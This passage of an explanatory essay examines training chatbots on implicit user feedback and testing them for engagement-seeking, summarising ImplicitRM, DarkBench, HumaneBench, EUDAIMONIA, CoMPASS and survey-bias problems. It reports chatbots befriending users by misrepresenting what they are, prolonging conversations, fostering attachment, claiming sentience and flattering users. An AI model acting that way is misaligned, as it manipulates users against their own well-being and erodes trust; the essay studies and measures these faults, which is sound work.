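Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address two other problems with implicit feedback. A user who does not copy an answer may still have liked it, and people copy some kinds of answer, such as facts, more often than others, such as small talk. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that

Y = Y* × T

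Here Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y* is 1 if they liked it, and T is 1 if they were inclined to act on their opinion. For each answer, the method separately estimates the probability that Y* is 1 and the probability that T is 1.

Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that a user liked an answer and a 20% chance that they were inclined to act. If they did not copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

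0.7 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 65%

A simpler method would have labeled this answer as disliked. The researchers tested ImplicitRM on datasets of rated answers, hiding most of the ratings to imitate implicit feedback. On one dataset, it explained 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 55% for the simpler method. On a harder dataset, the figures were 31% and 12%.

This is an improvement, but it does not help to identify motives. The equation assumes, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that users copy an answer only if they liked it. That assumption is reasonable for copying but not for replying. If users liked half of a chatbot's responses, and replied to 80% of the ones they liked and 40% of the ones they disliked, a third of all replies would follow a response the user disliked. ImplicitRM would count all of those replies as signs of liking.

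More detailed records have a similar limitation. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked people's mouse movements and, through their webcams, where they looked. With this data, the accuracy of predicting which of two answers someone preferred rose from 55% to 64%. But these were immediate preferences, so the extra data would not show whether an answer still seemed good a week later.

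Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one widely available, optional mode in which the chatbot is trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would also pick its role, such as a coach that challenges them or a concierge that does what they ask. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for work such as coding.

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but after weeks of repetition it can keep the user from facing the truth. No rating of a single answer would reveal this. The paper describes three kinds of training signal that might, in order of increasing cost:

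- Markers in a single response that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user see another person's point of view.
- Predictions of how a conversation will turn out.
- Comparisons of whole conversations, based on which left the user with less regret or greater clarity.

The paper is an argument and does not test such a mode. Making the mode optional partly answers the worry about paternalism, but it makes the results harder to interpret. People who choose a coach probably differ from those who don't, and someone who can't stop using a chatbot may be especially unlikely to choose one that tells them to stop. A company could invite randomly chosen users to try the mode, then compare everyone invited with everyone else.

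### Current tests for retention-seeking

Developers can also test a chatbot for hooks before anyone uses it. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behavior. Its "user retention" category covers attempts to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. Across 14 models, such attempts appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, and the category would miss teasers that don't express friendship.

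HumaneBench, a benchmark from the group Building Humane Technology, tests 15 models on 800 scenarios against eight principles, including respect for the user's attention, according to Built In. ForkLog reports that even without special instructions, models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation. When the testers told the models to disregard human well-being, 10 of the 15 began to behave harmfully. A model that scores well may therefore still behave harmfully in a companion app that gives it a manipulative system prompt, so companies should test the finished product, including its instructions.

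*EUDAIMONIA* draws on real messages to ChatGPT and checks models' responses against nine requirements, including the one against engagement hooks. Among models released in September 2026, Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, failed 67.3%, so developers can evidently improve quickly. In longer conversations, the failure rates for Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 20.1% and 24.0%, partly because each check then covers several replies. These figures combine hooks with other faults, such as flattery and failing to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, so a low total does not guarantee few hooks.

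Some of these other faults may also prolong use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and users who are already absorbed may prompt such messages. But rewarding long conversations could favor these messages even if they don't cause the extra length.

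In the newest test, *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had one AI model play users who became steadily more attached to a chatbot over as many as 12 exchanges. When the simulated user simultaneously treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it and relied on it, six of eight models encouraged this significantly more than they encouraged similar behavior in ordinary conversations.

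That result comes from the main AI judge. A second judge scored the same conversations and reached the opposite conclusion in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. The two judges' scores still had a correlation of 0.80 across all the conversations, because both ranked the eight models in the same order. A company can probably trust such a test to identify the worst of several very different models, but it should be more careful about using one judge to decide whether a small change to its own model made things worse.

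All these tests examine the chatbot's behavior, so none can show whether users benefit. They are most useful as a quick way to screen chatbots before an experiment with real people.

### Missing answers and flattery

Later answers will always be scarcer than replies. Still, if a company with 10 million sessions a day asked about 1% of them and 20% of the people it asked answered, it would get 20,000 answers a day. That is plenty for comparing two versions, though training a good predictor might take months of data.

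Delay is harder to avoid. If a company releases a new version every month, it can't wait six months to learn whether each one made people lonelier. It can use the three-day survey to make each decision and the long-running group to check whether the survey is still a good guide to long-term effects. Questions about regret or loneliness also intrude on people's privacy. Anderson and colleagues recommend asking only people who have agreed and collecting as little data as possible.

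Many people who commit to a study will answer follow-up questions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily use of a companion chatbot with daily word games, then surveyed participants four weeks after the study ended. It got answers from 65 of the 78 people who had used the chatbot and 65 of the 77 who had played the games. Only 14 had kept using the chatbot, while 40 had kept playing the games. The researchers could not have learned this during the study, when both groups had a daily task. Ordinary users have made no commitment to a study, so far fewer would reply.

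The people who reply may not be typical. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair if both versions have the same effect on who answers, but hooks might make enthusiasts more willing to respond. For example, a company might survey 1,000 users of each version. With clean endings, 200 answer and 140 of them say the chatbot helped, or 70%. With hooks, 200 similar users answer and only 120 say it helped, or 60%, but 40 extra enthusiasts also answer and all say yes. The result for hooks is then 160 out of 240, or 67%, so the survey shows a gap of about 3 points instead of 10. The company should compare response rates between versions and pay a random sample of nonrespondents to answer.

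Even if everyone replied, flattering responses could still get the highest ratings. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in Science by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models made users more dependent on them and less inclined to act for the good of others. A user whose chatbot wrongly took their side in a quarrel may be just as pleased three days later, so a model trained to predict that user's answer would learn to reward flattery.

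It would help if developers surveyed users about events instead of opinions, such as whether they have since spoken to the person they quarreled with and whether the two are on better terms. Developers should also test the chatbot on quarrels in which the user is clearly wrong, and block its launch if it takes the user's side, however high its ratings are.
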